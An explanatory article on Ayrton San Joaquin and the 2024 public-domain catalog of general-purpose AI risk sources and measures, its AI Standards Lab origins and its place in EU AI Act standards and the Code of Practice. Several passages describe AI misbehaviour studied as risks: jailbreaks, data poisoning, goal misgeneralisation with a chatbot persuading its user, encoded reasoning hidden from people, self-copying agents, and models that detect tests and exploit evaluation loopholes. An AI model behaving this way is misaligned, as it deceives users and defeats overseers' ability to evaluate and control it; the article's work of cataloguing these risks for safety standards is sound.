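# Ayrton San Joaquin's work on the sources of AI risk and the measures against them

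## Who Ayrton San Joaquin is and what AI risk management means

Ayrton San Joaquin is a researcher in AI safety and governance at the AI Standards Lab, a non-profit organisation that drafts text for AI safety standards. He and Rokas Gipiškis are joint first authors of *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). It catalogs what can go wrong with general-purpose AI (GPAI), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and what developers can do about it. The catalog is mainly for policymakers, regulators, safety engineers and members of standards committees. Its entries are in the public domain, so a committee can copy them into its own draft and edit them without giving credit. The European Union's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to such committees, so they have an obvious use for ready-made text.

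### Career

San Joaquin's résumé lists an honours degree in data science with a minor in philosophy from Yale-NUS College in Singapore, which he attended from August 2018 to May 2023. *Yale-NUS alumnus contributing to AI research* (Hisham, 2025), a profile for the college, gives his major as Mathematical, Computational and Statistical Sciences and his class as 2022.

His first research was on attacks on machine learning models. From May 2021 to March 2022 he worked in a laboratory for data privacy and trustworthy machine learning at the National University of Singapore, in a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind. He wrote his bachelor's thesis there on privacy and data poisoning, which means adding manipulated examples to a model's training data. Part of the thesis went into a paper at a leading computer security conference in 2022. That summer he joined a training programme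 at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, where he studied how models fail and how to make them more robust.

From September 2023 to August 2024, he worked in Singapore for the French National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS). He led a Franco-Singaporean team on efficient fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model further on selected examples, with less computation than its original training. He also assembled the Tagalog portion of SeaEval, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models.

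San Joaquin joined the AI Standards Lab as a research analyst in August 2024. In his résumé, he describes the job as contributing to the EU's Code of Practice. In February 2025 he presented the catalog as a poster in Paris, at two events held alongside the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments. He then co-wrote *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), on how to retire benchmarks that no longer measure what they should. The most recent public evidence of his employment at the Lab is from April 2026, when Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues thanked him in the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and listed the Lab as his affiliation.

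### The AI Standards Lab

The AI Standards Lab began in March 2023 as a pilot project in AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, under the Dutch standards expert Koen Holtman. In a recruitment notice that December, the Lab described itself as a bridge between AI safety research and government efforts to regulate the technology. Its analysts read the research literature and rewrite it in the language of standards, following a house style guide. They produce "risk checklists" that list risk sources, harms and measures. In the notice, the Lab offered research analysts 25 to 35 dollars an hour for eight to twelve months of this work.

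The checklists were meant for JTC21, the joint committee in which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards for the AI Act. By May 2024 one of its working groups was adding entries to its own risk catalogue. Holtman had written a guide to help newcomers prepare contributions, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The group also expected to borrow from existing standards on medical devices.

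Several people are credited with founding the Lab. Gil, a mechatronics engineer who had worked on surgical robots, calls himself a co-founder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's staff profile of Chin Ze Shen describes Chin as a founding member who had spent more than a decade as a reservoir engineer in oil and gas. Holtman, Gil and Chin all co-authored the catalog. Gil and Chin came from industries where engineers had used written procedures to manage physical danger long before anyone proposed doing so for language models, and the catalog borrows heavily from that tradition.

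Gil puts the Lab's funding at more than a million dollars. Three grants account for part of that:

| Funder | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, 2024 | $184,000 | Joint with Holtman Systems Research |
| Jaan Tallinn, 2025 | $328,000 | Joint with Holtman Systems Research; $100,000 depends on matching donations |
| Open Philanthropy, undated | $200,000 | For AI standards and risk management frameworks |

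Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through a process in which outside evaluators recommend amounts. The 2024 figure comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). According to the Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the main panel of evaluators recommended nothing for the Lab in the following round, and the whole sum came from two smaller panels, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness. Good Ventures, a foundation that publishes Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists the third grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The Lab's backers are thus largely people who already think such risks are serious. This is useful context for reading a list of risks, but it does not make any entry wrong.

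### Stated views

San Joaquin has published his own opinions only in two short essays on his website and the interview with Hisham. He told Hisham that he cares more about how AI affects the people who use it than about record-breaking systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players. He said, without giving figures, that the safety of people's interaction with AI is "an underserved area of research in terms of talent and ...". After the Paris meetings, he saw a need for more international coordination and was pleased by progress on open-source infrastructure for building safe AI.

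He also gives the humanities and social sciences a central role. He told Hisham that class discussions of concentrated power and negative externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction) had helped him in research, as had the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it. In each case, a technology can work exactly as its designers intended and still do damage that testing the technology alone would not reveal.

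The earlier essay, *My Core Values* (2022), makes a similar point about goals. San Joaquin calls technical solutions "necessary but insufficient" and argues that people should re-examine the goal along with the solution. His example is Amazon's recruitment tool. The company's past hiring decisions were biased against women, so copying them was not a neutral goal, though it could look like one to people who hadn't noticed the bias. He also argues that diverse teams build better products, because people who know the setting where a product will be used, or who will be affected by it, can spot pitfalls that others miss.

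In *Research Directions* (2023), he writes that knowing when to lose trust in a system means knowing when it will fail, which requires knowing its weak points and when someone can exploit them. He harshly criticised the commercial models of the day because simple text-based attacks could get past their safeguards. He also doubted the main technique behind those safeguards, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the answers they prefer. He considered RLHF superficial and thought it could reward deception. He asserts the second point more than he argues for it, but the mechanism is easy to see. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so training can favour answers that are convincing but wrong.

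He also criticizes such techniques for assuming that everyone shares the same values. He wants AI aligned to the public interest, with a say for everyone affected, especially people in what he calls the Majority World, the countries historically left out of decisions about technology. One way he proposes to pursue this is to work on languages with little training data, as he did with his Tagalog dataset. He raises the question of whether AI systems might themselves have moral worth but leaves it open.

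San Joaquin calls the goal trustworthy AI, which he defines as AI that does no harm even when someone misuses it, that people can interpret and understand, that is fair to its users, and that protects privacy. If the first condition is taken literally, hardly any useful tool could meet it, since even a kitchen knife can do harm when misused. Risk management sets a lower, more workable standard. People who practice it estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and look for ways to reduce either.

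### The vocabulary of risk

Gipiškis and colleagues took their terms largely from the AI Act and international standards. In a hypothetical case that illustrates these terms, one company trains a large language model. A second company builds the model into an app that answers questions about medicines, and adds a filter to block dangerous answers.

The language model is a **GPAI model**, meaning it can handle many different kinds of task. Those tasks may all lie within a single field. For example, the authors would count a biology model that both solves chemical synthesis equations and generates treatment plans. The app is a **GPAI system** because at least one of its components is a GPAI model. Both companies are **providers**, the first upstream and the second downstream. The patient who types in a question is an **end-user**.

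Suppose the app tells a patient to take ten times the proper dose, and the patient falls ill. The illness is the **harm**, a term the authors also apply to damage to property and the environment and to "negative social development". **Risk** is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The definition leaves open how to combine the two, so people can reasonably disagree about whether an app that misdescribes a mild side effect every day is riskier than one that recommends a fatal dose once in ten years.

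A **risk source** is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. It could be an outdated dosage table in the training data, or something people do or fail to do, such as a patient leaving out their weight. A **risk management measure** is anything designed to lower risk, alone or with other measures, by identifying, reducing or preventing it. The filter and a written record of how the first company collected its data are both measures. A measure can also become a risk source. If the filter blocks every mention of overdose, it also blocks the advice that a poisoned patient needs.

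A bad dosage table in one small app does limited damage, but if several hundred health services build on the same model, the error reaches all of their patients at about the same time. The AI Act defines **systemic risk** as large-scale risk from the most capable GPAI models to health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread in this way from a model's developer along the chain to the final products. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but a model can also qualify on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

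Other documents use these terms differently, which causes confusion. Some standards call a risk source a "hazard". The AI Risk Repository, a large public database, lists as "risks" roughly what the catalog calls risk sources. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so risk can include unexpected benefits. They prefer the narrower tradition of product safety, in which risk always concerns harm. The catalog's definition belongs to that tradition.

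Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages. In planning, the company making the medicines app would decide what the app is for, who will use it and how much risk to accept. In identification, it would find the risk sources and the events they could lead to, including foreseeable misuse. In analysis, it would estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and in evaluation it would compare those estimates with the limits it set during planning. In mitigation, it would reduce the risk until it is acceptable. The catalog mainly helps with identification and mitigation. It leaves the estimates to each user and treats the decision about acceptable risk as partly a moral one, which a company's engineers should not make alone.

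It remains uncertain how well any of this works for GPAI. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI-specific risk management standards predate such models and address AI built for narrow purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a growing number of frameworks from governments and companies, but finds only limited evidence that the practices in them work in the real world.

### Law, code of practice and technical standard

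Three kinds of document can require or recommend such measures, and they differ in legal force. The AI Act is a law, so companies must comply with it, and authorities can fine those that do not. However, it states many duties in general terms. For example, if the language model poses systemic risk, the company behind it must assess and mitigate that risk, but the Act does not give a test procedure.

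A code of practice is more detailed, and signing it is voluntary. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice gives GPAI providers a way to show that they meet the Act's duties. A provider that doesn't sign still has those duties and must show compliance another way.

A technical standard usually goes into more detail, including definitions, procedures and records. Experts in standards bodies write it, and following it is normally voluntary too. Once the EU has officially cited a harmonised standard, a company that follows it gets what Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, call the presumption of conformity. Authorities then start by assuming that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. JTC21 drafts these standards for the AI Act. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) describe it in a public guide, *standard setting*, which Holtman helped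 to update in 2025. An international standard such as ISO 31000 does not provide this presumption by itself.

The catalog has none of these kinds of force. Each entry describes a risk source or a measure but leaves out when anyone should use the measure, so that drafters can take the description and add whatever obligation they choose.

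## The 2024 catalog of risk sources and measures

Gipiškis and colleagues wrote 192 entries for the catalog, 109 of them on risk sources and 83 on risk management measures. They sorted the entries into seven parts by subject.

| Part | Example of an entry | Risk sources | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Fine-tuning data that an attacker has poisoned | 16 | 11 |
| Evaluations | Test questions that leak into training data | 26 | 27 |
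| Attacks and failures | Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards | 12 | 0 |
| Agency | AI systems that copy themselves to other computers | 12 | 5 |
| Deployment | Releasing a model to a small group first | 1 | 26 |
| Cybersecurity | Leaks of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | 4 | 5 |
| Impacts | Deepfakes that combine images, audio and video | 38 | 9 |

One entry in the deployment part seems to be mislabeled. The catalog lists "Release strategy disagreement between developers" as a measure, but it describes a risk. If one company releases a capable model without restrictions, malicious users can turn to that model, and other companies' caution achieves little.

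The parts on evaluations and deployment contain 53 of the catalog's 83 measures. The part on attacks has none, although defences against some of those attacks, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, appear elsewhere. The part on impacts lists no measures for the 23 risk sources that concern society, finance, cyberattacks and weapons. Watermarks on AI output, which could help against deepfakes, are listed under deployment. The catalog has no specific measure for financial markets, where many firms using similar models could all sell at once.

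The part on agency covers systems that pursue an objective by acting on their surroundings. Three of its five measures are experimental and the other two are tests. A company could learn from this part how to check an agent for untruthful answers, but would find no established way to prevent such answers.

### What an entry contains

Each entry has a type, a title and a description in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook. The entry on goal misgeneralisation, for example, defines it as a failure in which a system seems to pursue the right objective in training but pursues a wrong one, often competently, once circumstances change. Its example is a scheduling chatbot whose user always met people in restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic. When the user asks for online meetings, the chatbot tries to persuade them that the restaurant is safe, because it learned to book restaurants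 rather than wherever the user preferred.

The entries do not specify when to use a measure, so a committee can agree on a definition of red teaming (simulated attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) before deciding who should have to do it.

The catalog labels fifteen measures "experimental". Safety laws often require engineers to take account of the state of the art, as does Article 8 of the AI Act. The European Commission defines the state of the art as what people in a field accept as good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research. Drafters can therefore use the label as a sign that a measure may be too immature to require.

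Risk sources have no such label, because the authors consider knowledge of all of them to be part of the state of the art. That seems too generous, since some entries describe attacks that researchers had already carried out, while others are partly conjecture. For example, the authors write only that encoded reasoning, in which a model hides its intermediate steps in text that people cannot interpret, "might naturally emerge". A hurried reader could miss the difference between such entries and the demonstrated attacks.

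### How the lists fit into safety engineering

Safety engineers in many industries work in a loop. They evaluate a product's risks, choose measures in response, sometimes change the product, and then evaluate it again, even after it has gone on sale. The authors drew a flowchart of part of this loop, from a finished model to the decision on whether to release it. They left out design, training, and the details of what happens after release.

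The list of risk sources serves step B of the flowchart, in which engineers try to identify everything that could give rise to harm. The main danger is overlooking something. Experienced specialists can connect a new product to past incidents, but formal safety processes assume that people make mistakes, and a checklist gives them a second chance to notice what they missed. The list of measures serves steps C, G and H, and step H varies with how the provider monitors its model. The measures are written from the viewpoint of a provider's own safety engineers, so a regulator or an auditor may have to adapt them.

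The authors consider Step F, judging whether a risk is acceptable, arguably the hardest step because it combines a technical question with a moral one. Engineers might estimate that the medicines app recommends a dangerous dose once in a million answers. Whether that is tolerable, given how many patients the app helps, depends on what society will accept. In an older industry, engineers may be able to look up the answer in a technical standard that legislators have approved, but new GPAI models have no such standard. The authors suggest that legislators and standards writers could develop tools and processes for making the decision, but propose none themselves.

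### When a measure creates a new risk

The entries on adversarial examples show how a measure can become a risk source. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model misbehave. It exploits spurious correlations, which are patterns that happened to go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. For instance, a specially designed sticker on a stop sign could make a self-driving car mistake the sign for a signal to accelerate. The same example can fool models with different architectures and training data, so an attacker may not need access to the car's model.

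The corresponding measure is **adversarial training**. Developers generate such inputs, pair them with the correct answers and train the model on them. Human experts, users or other AI systems can supply the inputs. In the car example, developers would train the model on many images of stop signs with misleading stickers so that it learns to label them all as stop signs.

Adversarial training can then cause **robust overfitting**, in which the model becomes worse, as training goes on, at resisting attacks on images it has not seen before. The decline is most noticeable after developers reduce the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. According to the catalog, researchers have observed this consistently across datasets and training algorithms. More training can therefore make the car easier to fool, and engineers would notice only if they kept measuring robustness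 on images outside the training set. The catalog lists robustness tests in its part on evaluations, so a reader who looks only at the neighbouring entries won't find them.

The same problem occurs with **robustness certificates**, an experimental measure that offers a mathematical guarantee against some attacks. If f(x) is the model's label for an image x, a certificate with radius r guarantees that

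f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r.

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the size of the change, calculated by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A large sticker may change the image by far more than r, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. An attacker who knows r can also find attacks efficiently by searching just beyond it. The catalog therefore lists the certificates as a measure and their exploitation as a risk source.

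Fine-tuning can create risks even when nobody intends harm. Suppose the company behind the medicines app fine-tunes the language model on ordinary patient leaflets. According to the catalog, such training can weaken the model's earlier safety training, even if all the new data are harmless and commonly used. The app could then give dangerous answers that the original model would have refused to give.

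One response is tamper-resistant safeguards, which developers train into an open-weight model so that later fine-tuning does not remove them. The authors write that these safeguards can survive even extensive fine-tuning, but they label the measure experimental. It is aimed mainly at people who remove safety restrictions on purpose, so it does not quite address accidental removal. Another experimental entry fits better. It suggests that red teams fine-tune an open-weight model before release to check whether its safety training survives, both for malicious users and for those adapting the model to a new task.

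### The taxonomy in the appendix

The seven parts overlap, and the authors intend them only to help readers find entries. In an appendix, they propose a systematic classification with separate schemes for harms and risk sources, to keep effects and causes apart. They think the AI Risk Repository fails to do this. One of its domains, for example, covers AI safety failures and limitations, which can be causes of harm as well as effects.

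The scheme for harms begins by asking whether the harm comes from an AI system's outputs and actions. If it does, it is a direct harm and falls into one of four groups:

- system and operational harms, such as cyberattacks and failures of infrastructure
- content safety harms, where the output itself is dangerous or abusive
- societal harms, such as fraud and manipulation
- legal and rights-related harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy

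All other harms are negative externalities. They include pollution from making and running the hardware, exploitation of the workers who make it, and the growing power of whoever builds the best AI.

The scheme has five dimensions for risk sources. The catalog does not apply them to its own entries, but the sticker on the stop sign could be classified as a source of direct, operational harm to a transport system.

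| Dimension | Options | Sticker on a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, partly intentional | Intentional |
| Entity | Human, AI, both | Human |
| Failure dynamics | Isolated failure, system failure | Isolated failure |
| Technical attributes | Capability, inadequacy | Inadequacy (poor adversarial robustness) |
| Stage of emergence | Before deployment, after deployment | Unclear |

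In a system failure, harm comes from the interaction of parts that each work as intended. The catalog's example is the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief stock market collapse to which the interaction of several trading algorithms contributed. In the simpler sticker example, the car crashes because its model misreads a sign.

The last row is harder to fill in because the model acquires its weakness in training, but the attack comes after deployment. Fine-tuning is similarly hard to classify, because the company behind the medicines app does it after the original model's release but before the app's release. The options within each dimension are meant to be mutually exclusive, which is difficult when several companies handle the same model in turn.

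The scheme is more useful for thinking of measures. If a risk is intentional, a provider can check who its customers are. If an AI system acting alone could trigger a risk, the provider can add human oversight. San Joaquin and the other authors do not insist on their scheme and consider a complete list more important than a well-organised one.

### Comparison with other lists

The AI Risk Repository, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains, is much larger. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, classified by cause and domain (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). It covers only risks, so the team keeps measures in a separate database, which *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes. The team extracted 831 measures from 13 documents, including 83 from the catalog.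 The MIT AI Risk Initiative lets anyone copy and adapt its data but requires credit, which the catalog's public-domain entries do not.

Like the catalog, MITRE ATLAS, a database from an American non-profit, pairs threats with measures. It covers only security, meaning the ways an adversary might attack or abuse an AI system, so it would exclude biased hiring or the electricity consumption of large models. Within that scope, however, its maintainers do more to keep it current. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that it is now released monthly and has a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. The catalog has no comparable way to sort its risk sources.

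In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, set out practices that developers of general-purpose models can use to identify, analyse and mitigate risks. The profile builds on a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, so developers can use it alongside both. This makes it a better starting point than the catalog for a company that already follows one of those documents. Gipiškis and colleagues did not tie the catalog's entries to any framework, which suits people who are still writing one.

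The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a web report, singled out the catalog for linking risk sources to measures, which many of the documents it reviewed did not do. The praise is fair, but most of the links are implicit. Entries have no field for them, and few descriptions name the risk that a measure addresses. Readers usually have to infer the connection from the titles or from which entries are adjacent.

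### Limits of the design

The authors did not rank the entries, because how likely and severe a harm is depends on the product and its users. As a result, help with making weapons appears in the same format as the use of unreliable social media data in stock trading, and a small company that can afford only three measures gets no advice on which to choose.

Several deployment entries describe methods for ranking risks, including the risk matrix. Users score the likelihood and severity of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. On the catalog's sample scale, a likelihood of 1 means less than 1% and a 5 means more than 90%. A severity of 1 is a mild inconvenience, and a 5 is a death or more than $10 million in damage. A near-certain inconvenience scores 5, the same as a death with a probability just under 1%. The severity scale stops at a single death, so a pandemic would be rated no more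 severe than a fatal car crash. The numbers are only meant as an illustration, but anyone assessing systemic risk would need a scale that goes much further.

The list is also incomplete, as the authors acknowledge, and they warn that any document based on it will be too. They deliberately left out most of the measures that four international standards on AI and information security already cover, which may be why the cybersecurity part is so short. A company that used the catalog alone could miss routine protections.

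In their discussion of risk assessment, Gipiškis and colleagues worry most about false negatives, when a provider wrongly concludes that it has dealt with a risk. For example, a red team may find nothing dangerous in a dangerous model. On the poster that San Joaquin presented in Paris, they wrote that measures for risks in the evaluation process itself are generally lacking. The catalog's part on evaluation does list 27 measures, but many of these are simply ways to evaluate a model or to keep test questions out of its training data. There is no specific measure, for example, for self-preference bias, in which a model used as a judge favours its own writing.

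Another obstacle is that a red-teaming exercise can take hundreds of hours of experts' time and delay a launch, so managers are tempted to move staff to product work. The authors warn that this can end in "safetywashing", where a company puts the appearance of safety ahead of actual risk management. They want providers to have procedures for deciding whether to stop a deployment when a model fails basic risk assessments, even if other interests favour going ahead.

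San Joaquin and co-authors ask regulators to be flexible with small and medium-sized providers. One company might strictly control who uses its model, while another might release the model openly but limit its dangerous capabilities. If a model poses no systemic risk, hiring outside specialists may cost more than the small reduction in risk is worth. They also suggest that a public institution host free safety tests. This would lower the expense, though a small company would still need people who can interpret the results.

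The catalog dates from October 2024, and newer evidence has made some of its entries outdated. Its entry on weapons includes the statement that current systems "do not significantly aid" people trying to make them, although it also mentions early signs of such aid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not demonstrate that the models provide such help, but a drafter should no longer copy the older statement unchanged.

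The entry on situational awareness, a system's understanding of its own circumstances, also needs revision. In 2024 the authors wrote that such awareness "may enable" more advanced systems to behave deceptively during evaluations. Bengio and colleagues found that models have since become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. The only measure listed for this entry is a benchmark for whether a model can recognise that it is being tested. A company could use it to discover that its other test results are unreliable, but would still need another way to find out what the model can do.

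## How the catalog was meant to serve EU rules, and what came of it

Gipiškis and colleagues wrote the catalog so that drafters could paste its entries into a technical standard or a code of practice. Copyright could have prevented this, since even a short definition normally belongs to whoever wrote it. The authors therefore released the entries, and their chapter on the steps of safety engineering, under Creative Commons Zero (CC0), which waives their rights in the text. The rest of the paper has a licence that requires credit. The authors could not waive other people's rights, so they also avoided copying significant passages from the books and papers they drew on.

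These precautions matter to CEN and CENELEC, which typically sell their standards, as Pouget and colleagues explain. If an entry contained a paragraph from someone else's textbook, they would need that author's permission to sell it.

The catalog was also meant to be neutral between legal systems, so that a British or American agency could use it too. Its descriptions are more neutral than its vocabulary. "GPAI model" is largely an EU term, while discussions of regulation in Britain and the United States often use "frontier model" or "foundation model". Because of this neutrality, the entries don't identify the legal duty that a measure would help a company meet, so drafters have to work that out.

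Ready-made text is attractive partly because the experts who write standards for CEN and CENELEC are unpaid volunteers. They must reach consensus before a draft can move forward. In their guide, Pouget and colleagues suggest that a standard for the AI Act could include checklists of risks that practitioners should know. A donor-funded group such as the AI Standards Lab can spend months on a checklist that volunteers have no time to write. Large companies can do the same, and critics of the standards system complain that well-resourced technology firms already dominate it.

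### The Code of Practice

Article 53 of the AI Act sets duties for all GPAI providers, mainly on documentation and copyright. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The catalog's entries on evaluations, deployment and cybersecurity are relevant to most of these duties. Article 56 provides for a code of practice that spells out how to meet the duties in both articles, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS.

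The European Commission launched the drafting of the Code of Practice in July 2024, and its AI Office, which supervises GPAI providers, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. More than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and government took part. Over three rounds of consultation, the experts considered more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. They published their first draft on 14 November 2024, a few weeks after the catalog came out, so they had little time to use the catalog in that draft but months to use it in later ones. Members of the working groups could still comment on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* until 30 March 2025.

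The final Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is the obvious place for material from the catalog because it covers systemic risk. The main dates for the Code and the Act come from the Commission and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What happens |
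|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

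During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything. It now has much stronger powers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the Office expects providers to have their documents ready and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, so he has seen the process from their side.

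The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. An earlier version of the page had 28 names. Eight of them, none a leading model developer, are no longer listed, and one company has joined. The Commission does not explain the changes there.

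The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, which gives the Lab another chance to offer text.

### Standards still to come

A harmonised standard would give the catalog's text more legal weight than the Code can, because only such a standard brings the presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for GPAI models, so the official process had not started, according to the European Parliament. The Commission instead presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard.

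The AI Act standards that CEN and CENELEC are now writing cover high-risk AI systems. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In May 2026, EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. A published standard brings the presumption of conformity only after the Commission assesses it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

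The standard closest to the catalog's subject, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (May 2026), is still a draft, which went to national standards bodies for comment. It sets out a process for finding hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, and controlling them throughout a system's life. An annex gives examples of hazards and the situations and harms they can lead to. Entries from the catalog would fit well there, although drafters would have to replace "risk source" with "hazard" and might have to narrow entries written for general-purpose models.

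It is not known whether the drafters used any of the catalog's text. The draft and the catalog define risk in the same way, but this is not evidence of influence, because the catalog took its definition from the AI Act, which the draft supports.

### Evidence that anyone used the catalog

The catalog's best-documented use is in research, where it supplied about a tenth of the measures in the MIT team's database. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, also lists the catalog as a source of possible controls, along with an MIT taxonomy and a Google security framework. This citation is weaker evidence of outside interest because Gil is an author of both papers.

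The evidence on the Code of Practice comes from the Lab's own people. San Joaquin's résumé lists "Contributing to the Codes of Practice of the EU AI Act" as his work at the Lab. The claim is modest and plausible, given how many people took part, but it does not show that the experts adopted anything he wrote or that his contribution came from the catalog.

Gil goes further and calls the Lab "a key contributor to the final GPAI Code of Practice". As a co-founder, he was in a position to know, but he has a reason to present the Lab's work favourably. He doesn't identify any passage that the Lab wrote or changed. The Commission's description of the drafting mentions groups of participants but no individual organisations. No independent confirmation of his claim has been found.

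Comparing the two texts does not settle the matter. Ziosi and colleagues describe current regulatory frameworks, citing the Commission's 2025 text, as sorting risk sources into several groups:

- capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks
- propensities, such as a tendency to make things up
- affordances, meaning what a model's setting lets it do
- other sources, such as a model's configuration and context

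The catalog covers many of the same topics, including cyberattacks, deception, persuasion and self-copying systems, but it arranges its entries mostly by stage of development and subject.

Such similarities do not show that the Code's drafters used the catalog. Gipiškis and colleagues aimed to summarise existing research, and anyone else summarising it would arrive at many of the same items. The different arrangement does not rule out copying either, since CC0 lets drafters reorganise and rewrite the text. Stronger evidence would be a distinctive sentence in both documents, or a written submission from the Lab followed by a matching change in the next draft.

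The lack of confirmation is also weaker evidence against influence than it may seem. Drafters who copy CC0 text need not credit anyone, and experts who write standards for CEN and CENELEC may not disclose their discussions or working drafts, so outsiders might never find out if a committee had copied entries from the catalog. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness could make it easier to trace the influence of the Lab and of much larger companies.

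### Turning a list into a decision

Even if drafters copied the whole catalog, a company would still need a way to decide when a model is safe enough to release. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written at the non-profit SaferAI, proposes one that borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. San Joaquin did not co-write it, and his résumé lists no post at SaferAI.

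A company first sets a **risk tolerance**, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Engineers cannot observe that probability directly, so they need indicators they can measure. A **key risk indicator** is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A **key control indicator** measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of dangerous requests they block.

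The company then adopts a rule that if the risk indicator reaches a certain threshold, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one. To set the thresholds, experts break a possible attack into steps and estimate how much the model would help with each.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with some invented figures. Suppose experts estimate that a model scoring 60% on the hacking tasks would create a 40% annual chance of such damage if it had no safeguards. Suppose also that the risk falls in proportion to the share of dangerous requests blocked. If p is the risk without safeguards and e is the share blocked, the company must ensure that

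p × (1 − e) ≤ 10%.

If p is 40%, e must be at least 75%. The rule would therefore be that if the model scores 60%, the safeguards must block at least three quarters of dangerous requests. If the company's best safeguards block only half, p cannot exceed 20%, and the company must settle for a less capable model. Campos and colleagues think this second case is common, because developers have few effective measures against the most serious risks.

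The result is only as accurate as the estimates. If the true risk without safeguards is 60%, blocking three quarters of requests leaves a risk of 15%, and the company exceeds its tolerance without knowing it. The rule still has an advantage over informal judgment, because outsiders can see which numbers the decision depends on and challenge them.

The catalog can be used to identify dangers and safeguards for this process, but not to set the 10%, 40% or 75% figures. The framework also calls for someone responsible for each risk, board members who oversee management, and auditors independent enough to challenge both, none of which a catalog can provide. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. The American aviation regulator, for instance, requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion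 flight hours.

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on risk management would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it also does not specify acceptable levels. Two companies could therefore follow the standard correctly and reach opposite decisions about similar products.

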